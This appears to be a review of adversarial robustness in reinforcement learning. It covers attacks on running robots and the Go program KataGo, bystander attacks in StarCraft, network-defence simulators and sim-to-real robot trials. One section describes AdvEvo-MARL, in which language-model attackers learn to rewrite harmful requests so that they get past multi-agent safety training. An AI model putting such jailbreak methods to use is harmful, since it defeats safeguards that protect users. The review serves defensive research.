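Training the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Mixing both opponents in training mostly prevented this, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than before. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. These attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had, but by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining had apparently stopped the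 sight of a fallen opponent from disrupting the runner's play, but had not taught the runner to get past one.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots in these sports were not especially skilled, so a better policy might have had no such weakness. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. It is a harder test because the best programs play far better than any human. They also learn by self-play, and an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

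KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. The attackers could only play legal moves, but during training they could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. They started from scratch and trained first against weak, early versions of KataGo, because an untrained attacker that loses every game has little to learn from.

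Training the first attacker took 20.4 days of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, and the rule barely weakened KataGo's ordinary play.

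A second attacker, trained against this defended version, found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's. The table shows how often it won as KataGo examined more positions per move.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Passing rule | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
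| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. More search clearly helped overall, but the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance because each figure comes from only 50 games.

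The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but human amateurs beat the attacker, so its wins do not come from being better at Go overall. Letting the attacker search more than 600 positions per move did not help it, though more search would probably help a player that won by general skill.

KataGo's predictions were badly overconfident in these games. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed only shortly before the capture, often one move before. By then, no move could save the ring. A critic's confidence therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who steers the game towards positions the critic misjudges.

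The weakness extends beyond one sequence of moves or one program. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and used the same strategy, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Other people have since beaten several other Go programs in the same way. The trained attacker itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It was trained to anticipate KataGo's replies, whereas a human could adapt the strategy to a different opponent.

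### Repeated repairs to KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that examined 32 positions per move. Anyone who tested the repair only against this attacker would have concluded that it worked.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the repaired versions for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it began to win again with a slightly different form of the same attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a follow-up study, repeated the test on two later versions. It also reports that after KataGo's developer added positions from new attackers to the training data in February 2024, a further attacker still won more than half its games.

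| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Retrained attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

These figures show that each repair left a weakness that a retrained attacker could exploit. They can't be used to judge whether KataGo became more or less robust over time, because the attackers had different amounts of training and KataGo searched to different depths.

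The repairs still had some effect. The first retraining of the ring attack took about half as much computing again as its original training, yet achieved only about half the win rate. Wang and colleagues think that much more defensive training could eventually make attacks require impractical amounts of computing. The 2024 study likewise suggests that the repairs made attacks harder and perhaps narrowed their range. The May 2023 version also lost less often when it searched more, so a defender can combine search with defensive training.

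### Attacks by bystanders

In the sports and in Go, the attacker is the victim's opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers that take no part in the victim's contest, such as another car on the same road. They tested these attackers in StarCraft II battles and in a simple driving simulator. In the battles, the victims had to defeat an army controlled by the game. Neutral units moved around the same map but could not harm the victims directly. Peng and colleagues kept the victims' policies fixed and trained the neutral units to make the victims fail.

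| Victim's task | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a motorway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The StarCraft victims had trained among neutral units that moved at random, so the presence of neutral units alone probably does not explain the losses. As with the truck, random behaviour in training did not prepare them for behaviour chosen to harm them. The driving results are harder to interpret because a neutral car can block the road, which might defeat any driver. A test like the one with the masked runner would help to show whether the neutral car confuses the driver or just obstructs it.

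On one StarCraft map, retraining the victims against fixed attackers raised their success rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered it from 95% to 35% when there was no attack. Retraining had similarly made Gleave and colleagues' runner worse against its normal opponent.

Peng and colleagues also tested PATROL, a defence that trains the victim to balance resistance to attack against normal performance. In the one-against-one battle, a victim with this defence won 98% of games without an attack and 82% under attack. When they retrained the attackers and changed how many there were, the victim's win rate under attack fell to 38%, while its win rate without an attack stayed at 98%. Retraining alone may not explain the fall, since the number of attackers also changed. PATROL was also designed for two-player contests, so bystander attacks are outside its intended use. Even so, the 82% win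 rate was a poor guide to how well the defence would work against different attackers.

### Changes to the starting state

An attacker can also make all its changes before the victim begins to act. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested this in Overcooked, a game in which one policy controls two cooks who make and serve soup. The policies had always started with empty counters and pots. Wang and Liu made up to three small changes to the kitchen that could also arise in normal play, such as leaving an onion or a dish on a counter. They chose the changes without training an opponent, by estimating how much each possible change would alter the policy's choices and combining those with the largest estimated effect.

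Their tests compare random and chosen changes under the same limit. The table gives average scores over six kitchen layouts, calculated from their results.

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, a defence against altered observations | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
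| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random changes to the starting kitchen removed almost 90% of the score of the policy trained only by self-play. Deliberately chosen changes lowered the score further, but most of the loss occurred because the policy had never seen a kitchen that started differently. In the running game, by contrast, random opponents did almost no harm, and only a trained attacker exposed the weakness. A random baseline shows whether a policy fails under unfamiliar conditions in general or mainly against a trained attacker, and the remedy may differ. In the kitchen game, varying the starting kitchens recovered much of the score.

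A policy that scores almost nothing in an altered kitchen gets too little reward there to learn from. Wang and Liu's own defence, BAT (boosted adversarial training), therefore first trains the policy to act in altered kitchens roughly as it would in the normal one, then continues with reinforcement learning in a mixture of normal and altered kitchens. The resulting policy scored higher than the others in all three conditions, including the normal kitchen. But the altered kitchens in training came partly from the same search method that supplied the chosen changes in the test, so the scores are weak evidence of how BAT would cope with a different method of attack. Its score also still fell by about 60% under chosen changes.

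### Training with an evolving attacker

If a policy trained against one attacker loses to the next, one response is to keep training the policy and the attacker together, as RARL does. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to groups of three language-model agents cooperating on a task. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed safety filters for language models also tend to weaken when attackers adapt to them.

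In AdvEvo-MARL, the attackers are language models that rewrite harmful requests to get past the defenders' safety training. They first learn from about 4,000 examples of known attack methods, so that they offer some challenge from the start. Attackers and defenders then train together by reinforcement learning. The attackers earn reward when the group's final output is harmful, and the defenders earn it for safe answers and for solving their task correctly. The defenders' reward gives safety twice the weight of the task in the first half of training and reverses the weights in the second half, because a group that refused every request would be safe but would not complete any tasks.

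To measure the benefit of an evolving attacker, Pan and colleagues trained other defenders against a fixed pool of attack prompts, then tested both sets of defenders on three kinds of attack. On NetSafe, which gives one agent in the group a malicious personality, attacks succeeded 12% less often against the defenders trained with evolving attackers. On the other two tests, which insert harmful text into messages between agents or into the user's request, training with evolving attackers helped only marginally.

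The 12% is probably a difference in percentage points, because Pan and colleagues elsewhere describe a rise in attack success from 28.33% to 38.33% as a 10% increase, although the relative increase is 35%. If the success rate started at 20%, a drop of 12 points would remove more than half of the successful attacks, while a relative drop of 12% would lower the rate only to 17.6%. Most of the published NetSafe rates are multiples of 1/101, which suggests about a hundred test cases. A difference of 12 points would then be about a dozen cases, enough to suggest a real benefit but not to measure it precisely.

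Pan and colleagues also found that the attackers' prompts became more varied late in training, as the defenders became more robust. They suggest that the variety caused the improvement. This is plausible, but the extra training could have made the defenders more robust even without more varied prompts.

The test attacks came from standard collections and methods, and none of the test attackers had trained against the finished defenders. The results therefore measure how well the defenders' training carried over to other known attacks, but not how they would do against an attacker trained to beat them. The repaired KataGo also did well until an attacker trained against it. A comparable test of AdvEvo-MARL would freeze both its defenders and the defenders trained on the fixed pool, then train new attackers against each set.

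## Network-defence experiments and a survey of the literature

A program that defends a computer network has to spot intruders from incomplete alerts and decide at every step how to respond. In practice, attackers change their methods and networks change their layout, so a policy trained on fixed parameters is likely to face both changes. Researchers train these defenders in simulators, mostly against scripted attackers, which follow a fixed plan and don't learn from the defender. Switching to a different script after training is therefore a milder test than letting an attacker learn against a defender whose policy no longer changes.

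### A small network and its penalties

MiniCAGE is a simulator modelled on the second CAGE challenge, a widely used test of automated network defence. Its network has 13 computers, or hosts, in three groups called subnets. Five belong to ordinary users, four form an enterprise subnet that includes the defender's own machine, and four form an operational subnet that includes a critical server. The attacker scans for hosts, exploits a service to get into one, raises its privileges there and moves on to another. It ultimately aims to disrupt the critical server as often as it can.

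The defender can analyse a host, set up a decoy service on it, remove an intruder who has not yet gained full privileges, or restore the host to a clean state. It observes 78 numbers, which cover each host's suspicious activity, known level of compromise, scans and remaining decoys. A successful break-in has a 5% chance of not showing up immediately.

The score consists entirely of penalties, so zero is the best possible. The defender loses 0.1 points for a compromised user host, 1 for a compromised enterprise host or critical server, and 10 for each disruption of the server. Restoring a host also carries a 1-point penalty, because it interrupts the work of whoever is using it, so a defender can't do well by restoring everything all the time.

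MiniCAGE has two scripted attackers. "B-line" heads straight for the critical server, while "Meander" tries to take over the whole network on the way there.

### Replacing the attacker

In *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained defenders with PPO against B-line, Meander or a mixture of the two, then tested each defender in all three conditions. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

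| Trained against | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Mixture | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The B-line specialist's score fell by 85 points when Meander replaced B-line, equal to the penalty for eight or nine disruptions of the server. About half of that drop occurred because Meander is the harder opponent; even the defender trained against it scored only −61.0. The other 43 points are the gap between the specialist's score against Meander and that defender's.

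The Meander specialist's failure is clearer. It did worse against B-line than against Meander, even though B-line is the easier opponent for a prepared defender, and it scored 60 points lower than the B-line specialist. It had presumably learned to expect a slow advance and reacted too late to a direct one.

### How much mixed training helps

McFadden and colleagues conclude that training on both attackers mitigates the problem, because the mixed defender outperforms the specialists on the mixture and also outperforms each specialist against the attacker it had not trained against. The results support the claim about unfamiliar attackers. Against B-line, the mixed defender scored −40.2, compared with −79.0 for the Meander specialist. Against Meander, it scored −79.2, compared with −104.1 for the B-line specialist. Neither pair of confidence intervals overlaps.

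On the mixture, however, the mixed defender scored −60.2 and the B-line specialist −61.4. The 1.2-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so the experiment does not show that mixed training helped there. The mixed defender also scored 21 points below the B-line specialist against the B-line attacker, and 18 points below the Meander specialist against the Meander attacker.

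Which defender is best depends on how often each attacker appears. If Meander carries out a share $q$ of the attacks, the average scores are

$$\text{B-line specialist: } -19.0-85.1q$$
$$\text{Mixed defender: } -40.2-39.0q$$
$$\text{Meander specialist: } -79.0+18.0q$$

On these figures, the mixed defender is best only when Meander makes up 46% to 68% of attacks. The test mixture was evidently about half and half, close to the 46% at which the mixed defender and the B-line specialist tie.

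A designer who does not know $q$ might judge each defender by its worst score, in which case the mixed defender and the Meander specialist tie at about −79. The mixed defender is the clearer choice under minimax regret, which compares defenders by the furthest each can fall behind the better specialist. That gap is at most 21 points for the mixed defender, but can reach 43 for the B-line specialist and 60 for the Meander specialist.

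A defender that could identify its attacker within a few steps might nearly match both specialists' scores. The defenders here could hardly do this, because their networks had no memory and their observations recorded only a little history, such as which hosts the attacker had already scanned.

### Reversing the order of moves

A turn-based simulator also needs a rule for who moves first. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders with the attacker moving first, with the defender moving first, and with the order chosen at random.

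| Order in training | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random order | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

The defender trained to move first scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the order was reversed. The reversed order was no harder, since a defender trained on it scored −15.8. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from relying on a fixed turn order, which no real attacker follows. Switching the defender trained to move second to moving first lowered its score by only about 5 points, and McFadden and colleagues do not explain the difference.

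Varied training was not the best preparation here either. When the order was random, the defender trained with the attacker always first scored −18.3, while the one trained on random orders scored −24.6, with no overlap between their confidence intervals. A defender trained in one fixed setting can evidently learn habits that work in both conditions, while one trained in another learns habits that fail badly in one of them. Designers may not notice that they have chosen a setting. The paper's main text gives defender-first as the simulator's original order, but the appendix describes the attacker as moving first.

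### Changes in the network layout

Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, changed the network instead of the attacker. They used the CAGE 2 scenario itself, with the same 13 hosts and two attackers. Their simplest test only shuffled the order in which the hosts appeared in the defender's observations.

After the shuffle, the score of a leading PPO defender from Cardiff University fell from −13.2 to −699.1 against B-line and from −16.3 to −520.5 against Meander. This defender receives its observation as one long list and identifies the host an alert concerns only by the alert's position in that list. With the order shuffled, an alert about the critical server might appear in the position reserved for a user's laptop.

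Ramamurthy and Dhir's own defender, GACD, receives the network as a graph, with hosts and subnets as points and permitted connections as links. A graph neural network describes each point using its own features and those of its neighbours, so the order in which the points are listed makes no difference. GACD then uses optimal transport, a method of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, to spread these descriptions evenly over a fixed space. This is meant to place even unfamiliar network states within a region where the policy has trained. Training also varies the network layout and the attacker, a form of domain randomisation.

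GACD scored −41.8 against B-line and −20.5 against Meander, with or without the shuffle. The shuffle also had no effect on an older graph-based defender by Nyberg and Johnson (2024), so the protection comes from the graph and does not require optimal transport. On the original list, however, GACD's penalty against B-line was three times the Cardiff defender's, although a single GACD policy had to handle both attackers while Cardiff's method used a separate policy for each. Ramamurthy and Dhir report that GACD needs 3 to 10 times as much training to match other leading defenders.

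They also changed the layout halfway through 100-step episodes, so this is one of the few tests of a dynamic threat. The table shows the average reward per step at three moments.

| Defender | Step 50 | Step 75 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GACD | −0.71 | −1.31 | −1.20 |
| Older graph-based defender | −0.92 | −0.88 | −1.07 |
| PPO trained on the old layout | −0.47 | −2.78 | −2.84 |
| PPO trained on the new layout | not in use | −1.03 | −0.59 |

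Ramamurthy and Dhir describe GACD's loss as minimal, but its penalty per step rose by 70% to 84%, and the older graph-based defender did slightly better after the change. Replacing the first PPO policy with one trained on the new layout worked better still by the end, but someone has to notice the change and switch policies at the right moment. GACD had also trained on the new layout, so the test shows that it can move between layouts it knows but does not show how it would cope with a sudden change to an unknown one.

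Graph-based defenders can also do worse when the network's size changes. Ramamurthy and Dhir tested seven versions of the older defender on subnets of 10 to 16 hosts, and each version did best at a different size. The one that scored −18.8 with 16 hosts scored −56.7 with 15. GACD scored between −15.0 and −19.4 at every size, but it had extra training on all seven test networks. Training GACD on more layouts eventually lowered its score. Its best version scored −28.8 with 64 layouts, −47.7 with 128 and −178.3 with 1,024.

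Changing the attacker did much less damage than in MiniCAGE. A GACD defender trained only against B-line scored −20.8 against Meander, and one trained only against Meander scored −15.9 against B-line. The graph may have helped, but the two studies also used different simulators and training procedures. Ramamurthy and Dhir do not give these defenders' scores against the attackers they trained on, so the size of any loss is unknown.

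### New addresses for the same machines

Learned attackers can be just as fragile. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained simulated intruders to break into a company's server subnet, find a piece of data and send it to an outside machine within 100 steps. The intruders trained on five versions of the network and were tested on a sixth. All six had the same machines, services and firewall rules, and differed only in their IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network.

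This was enough to defeat intruders whose decisions depended on particular addresses, even though they had done well on the familiar versions. The same plan of attack would still have worked, but they had learned it as a sequence of steps between machines identified by number.

An intruder that replaced addresses with descriptions, such as "a controlled host with port 22 open", transferred its skill much better. When several machines fit the same description, however, it typically picks one at random. Two other intruders used meta-learning, which trains a neural network so that a few further updates adapt it to a new task. They recovered part of their performance, but only after practising on the sixth network. One practised there for 150 episodes, which a real intruder could hardly expect to do undetected.

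Intruders built on pretrained language models had the highest success rate on the new addresses, without further training. They needed far more computation per decision and sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions. The comparison doesn't show why they did better, because they had also learned from large amounts of text before the experiment.

### Relearning after a change of attacker

Masukawa and colleagues designed CyberWorld to shorten the time a defender needs to relearn when the attacker changes. CyberWorld learns a world model of the network and trains its policy mostly on episodes that this model generates. They argue that what the model has learned about the network's fixed mechanisms remains useful when the attacker changes, whereas a policy fitted directly to one attacker has no such separate knowledge to reuse.

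Their theory makes the argument more precise. Let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mech}}$ be the model's largest error about how the network responds to actions, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{strat}}$ its largest error about the new attacker's choices, both as total-variation distances. The best policy for the model then falls short of the truly best policy by at most

$$\frac{4\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mech}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{strat}}\right)$$

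where $R$ is the largest possible reward or penalty. Knowledge of the mechanisms reduces one error for every attacker, but the defender still has to learn the other anew. The bound is also very loose. CyberWorld trains with $\gamma=0.997$, and at that value the two errors must add up to less than about 0.15% before the bound rules out even the largest conceivable loss. Masukawa and colleagues acknowledge, too, that CyberWorld does not learn the mechanisms and the attacker's strategy as separate parts. Its predictions may therefore contain the old attacker's habits.

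The experiments measure how quickly a defender learns from scratch. In CyberWheel, another network simulator, the defender sees alerts and tries to trap scripted attackers by placing decoys. On a network of 15 hosts, the graph-based version of CyberWorld first beat a simple fixed rule after an average of 3,600 to 15,750 steps, depending on the attacker. Ordinary PPO took 2.3 to 3.1 million steps against three attackers and never succeeded against the fourth. These averages count only the training runs that succeeded.

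Much of that advantage did not come from the world model, since a PPO defender with the same graph-based input first beat the rule after about 4,000 to 26,000 steps. But the PPO defender often failed to sustain this performance and incurred heavy penalties for placing too many decoys, whereas CyberWorld was more stable. Every defender in this comparison started from scratch against its own attacker, so the comparison does not show whether CyberWorld's model stays useful when a new attacker arrives. A direct test would train CyberWorld against one attacker, switch to another, and count the steps it needs to recover.

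### A survey of 66 papers

McFadden and colleagues also examined how often published research allows for changing conditions. They searched three databases in April and December 2025 and found 1,603 papers after removing duplicates. They kept the 363 that came from a highly ranked venue, or that came from a reputable publisher and averaged more than ten citations a year. Screening for topic, language and length left 66 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, whose main contribution was applying deep reinforcement learning to a security problem.

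Two reviewers independently checked every paper for 11 methodological faults and marked each fault as present, partly present or absent. They settled disagreements by discussion and gave ambiguous papers the benefit of the doubt. One fault was failing to deal with "non-stationarity", meaning that the conditions of the task change over time. On this fault the reviewers initially agreed about 78.8% of the papers. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

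$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both reviewers had assigned their marks at random in the same proportions. The published κ of 0.663 implies a $p_e$ of about 37%. The reviewers therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over chance, which suggests that identifying the fault takes some judgement.

| Treatment of changing conditions | Papers | Share |
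|---|---|---|
| Not handled | 23 | 34.9% |
| Handled only in part | 13 | 19.7% |
| Handled, or not relevant to the task | 30 | 45.5% |

The most common fault was assuming that other actors, such as the attacker in a defence task, behave in a fixed way. The last row includes papers whose task did not change, so the share of faulty papers among those that needed to address the problem is probably higher than 55%.

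These figures describe research practice. McFadden and colleagues did not retest the policies or follow any into use, so a paper that leaves out changing attackers may still contain a policy that would cope with them. Only seven of the 66 papers address network defence, so the figures mostly reflect other areas. The largest groups, with 15 papers each, cover detecting intrusions and creating inputs that fool security software. Readers cannot work out the share for the seven network-defence papers because the results for individual papers are not published. The survey also excluded systems in which several agents learn, which may have removed some studies where attackers and defenders train together.

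### False assurance from static tests

McFadden and colleagues warn that a system can look effective in a static test and then fail as conditions change, at first unnoticed. One of their experiments shows how a test can hide such a weakness. They trained agents to find SQL injection flaws, which let an intruder enter database commands in a website's input fields. Some sites "sanitise" their input by filtering out dangerous text. One group of agents trained on sites both with and without this protection, and another only on sites without it.

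On unprotected sites, the two groups found 88.5% and 88.7% of the flaws, too close to show a difference between them. Both did far worse on protected sites, where they found 41.1% and 29.8%. The confidence intervals for these last two figures overlap slightly, which leaves some doubt about the benefit of the broader training.

A weak attacker can be equally misleading, because almost any defender scores well against an attacker that rarely makes progress. When Ramamurthy and Dhir enlarged their network to 1,000 hosts, GACD scored −2.4 against Meander, by far its best result against that attacker. They attribute this to the difficulty of designing a good attacker for large networks.

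McFadden and colleagues judged that 40.9% of the surveyed papers relied at least partly on oversimplified environments. MiniCAGE, for example, has 13 hosts and two attack scripts, and provides a clear record of suspicious activity on every machine. A score of −19.0 there does not predict how well a policy would defend a company network, where alerts are often late or missing and intruders can change their plan when they find a decoy.

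## Trials on real machines

A simulator can test a policy only against the effects programmed into it. A real machine also has every effect the programmers left out, including late sensor readings, play between gears and friction that varies from spot to spot. Because these effects are all present at once, the test is more realistic but failures are harder to explain.

Researchers also run few hardware trials, because a person usually has to reset the machine after each attempt and a bad failure can break it. In ten attempts, a policy with a true success rate of 80% has about a 12% chance of succeeding six times or fewer.

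Unpublished failures can distort the evidence further. Suppose 20 teams each give five attempts to a policy that succeeds half the time. There is a 47% chance that at least one team sees all five attempts succeed. If only that team publishes, readers will think the policy is far more reliable than it is.

### Pushing a puck with a robot arm

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained policies in simulation to push a puck across a table to a random target, then ran them on a real arm without further training. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction, the table's height, the delay between actions and the noise in the sensors. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently given the same commands.

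| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| No memory, randomised | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Last eight states and actions as input, randomised | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Recurrent memory, randomised | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The contrast between 0% and 89% overstates the effect of randomisation, because the better policy also had a memory. The two policies without memory give a fairer comparison. The randomised one succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts and the other in 0 of 10. If the two were equally good, chance would give the randomised policy all eight successes only about once in 650 experiments. The other policy might still succeed sometimes, since a policy with a true success rate of 25% would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

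The benefit of memory is less certain. The recurrent policy's success rate was 22 percentage points higher than the randomised policy's without memory, but the standard error of that difference was about 15 points.

Peng and colleagues then retrained the recurrent policy several times, each time leaving out one kind of variation.

| Left out of training | Success on the real arm | Real attempts |
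|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Varied arm masses | 64% | 22 |
| Varied puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Varied delay between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

There were too few attempts to tell whether delay or noise mattered more, but both seem to have mattered more than the mass of the arm. Varying only mass and friction in simulation could therefore miss the conditions that cause the most trouble on a real machine. Training with noise may also protect against problems other than noisy sensors, because it makes a policy less likely to rely on very precise readings.

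In another test, the researchers attached a packet of crisps to the underside of the real puck to make it more slippery. The recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time, but its training had covered a fifty-fold range of puck friction, which probably included the friction of the modified puck.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

Two years later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI attempted a much harder task in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Existing software worked out the moves to solve the cube, and the policy had to carry them out with a five-fingered hand by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube over. The policy trained only in simulation, while a program automatically widened the parameter ranges. Akkaya and colleagues report that this method greatly improved transfer to the real world.

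Even with randomisation, training still needed an accurate simulator. Given the same commands, the last two joints of each simulated finger bent by roughly equal amounts, whereas in the real hand the joint nearer the palm bent first. The researchers added simulated tendons and pulleys to reproduce the real hand's motion, then adjusted the model to match recorded movements. Together, these changes improved performance significantly.

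Parts of the hand also broke and its cables wore out, so the team moved the cables inside the fingers and upgraded the devices that keep the tendons tight, which made the finger tendons last about five to ten times longer. To avoid breakages, they manually set the motors' maximum force as low as the hand could reliably work with. Two policies tested weeks apart on a machine like this may face different conditions, even if nobody deliberately changes anything.

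Akkaya and colleagues also looked for evidence that the policy learns about its current conditions during use. They tested this in simulation, where they could erase the policy's memory, redraw the dynamics or disable a joint. If the memory holds useful information about the hand and the cube, performance should worsen when the memory is erased or out of date, then recover as the policy gathers new evidence. They report clear signs of this learning.

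Of the three tests, erasing the memory best isolates its effect because the hand and the cube stay the same. A broken joint makes the task physically harder, so a drop in performance after the break does not necessarily mean that the policy's memory was out of date. All three tests are limited to changes that the simulator can represent. On the real hand, the policy may have succeeded by adapting to effects missing from the simulator, but it could also have succeeded by simply tolerating them. Peng and colleagues' comparison of policies with and without memory provides more direct evidence from hardware, although it is statistically weak.

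### Lap times and safety

Lap times measure how much a cautious policy slows a racing car. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a one-eighth-scale car on a 17-metre track. They fitted their simulator to 36 minutes of driving by a human expert. During training, they multiplied the simulator's parameters by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of up to 0.1.

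As Czechmanowski and colleagues varied the friction more, laps became slower but the car strayed less from the track. When they varied all the car's parameters, including its mass and weight distribution, laps were slower still and the car strayed further than with friction alone, so more randomisation was not always safer. They suggest that the policy had to drive cautiously because it had no memory from which to work out the car's current behaviour. They do not say whether these laps were on the real track or in simulation, so the result is not clear evidence about hardware.

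For the real track, they chose a policy trained with a small variation in friction (a standard deviation of 0.02) and compared it with a human expert, who had come fifth in a Polish indoor championship for model cars, and with model predictive control (MPC). MPC is a classical method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the car, in this case the one used in the simulator. Each drove 20 laps. The last column gives how far the car was off the track multiplied by how long it stayed there, averaged per lap.

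| Driver | Fastest clean lap | Average lap | Off-track error (metre-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 5.56 s | 5.77 s | 0.0022 |
| MPC | 5.64 s | 5.80 s | 0.0008 |
| Human expert | 5.85 s | 5.94 s | 0.0197 |
| Policy trained without motor and steering delays | 6.43 s | 6.79 s | 0.0012 |

The learned policy drove the fastest clean lap, but its average lead over MPC was only 0.036 seconds, less than the standard error of about 0.044. MPC also had less than half as much off-track error. Czechmanowski and colleagues conclude that the policy outperformed both MPC and the human driver, but these results don't show that it drove better than MPC overall. Its lead over the human is clearer, though the track was more slippery than those the human usually raced on.

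The policy trained without motor and steering delays averaged laps 18% slower than the main policy's because it turned the wheel too late. Leaving out varied delays also made performance much worse in the puck experiment.

Another policy, which set the speed of the wheels directly, failed more severely. The main policy set only how quickly that speed changed. The two performed equally well in simulation, but on the real track the policy that set speed directly often went more than 20 centimetres over the edge and could not complete ten laps without crashing. Limiting abrupt changes of speed evidently made the main policy less dependent on the simulator's accuracy.

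Earlier results from other vehicles also vary. Czechmanowski and colleagues cite two projects in which learned policies lost to classical controllers on physical model cars, in one case even after further training on the car itself. They also cite a 2023 drone-racing project in which a learned policy beat expert human pilots.

### A policy and a classical controller on the same test bench

Yonezawa and colleagues tested a randomised policy against a classical controller in simulation and on hardware. When a driver accelerates suddenly, small gaps between the gears close with a jolt and the car shakes. Their test bench reproduces this with three connected masses, a motor and an adjustable gap. The classical controller, an H₂ controller, is designed to keep average vibration low in the nominal model. They also tested the two combined, with the policy adding a limited correction to the H₂ controller's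 command.

The table shows the error between the intended and actual motion, so lower is better. The figures for the two learned methods are averages over five training seeds.

| Test | Randomised policy | H₂ controller | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, nominal model | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Simulation, random parameters | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Simulation, extreme parameters | 1.48 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
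| Test bench, 5 mm gap | 0.400 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| Test bench, 7.5 mm gap | 0.546 | 0.369 | 0.361 |

In simulation, the randomised policy did better than the H₂ controller at extreme parameter values. On the test bench, its error was about 50% higher than the H₂ controller's, even though both gaps were within its training range. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect that the bench had uneven springs and extra motor friction, neither of which their simulator included. Friction would also explain why the policy left the mass slightly away from its target. Training with varied masses, damping and gaps had apparently not prepared the policy for these effects.

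The policy was a small network trained for only 500 episodes, and Yonezawa and colleagues think it had not been trained enough. More training might have narrowed the difference, so this result doesn't mean that classical controllers are generally better.

The combination had the lowest error on the bench, by 11% with the smaller gap but only 2% with the larger one. Results from the five training seeds were very similar, but Yonezawa and colleagues give no repeat measurements for the H₂ controller, so the 2% difference may not be reliable. The recordings show that the correction helped by opposing the H₂ controller's command just before the gap closed, which slowed the motor and softened the collision.

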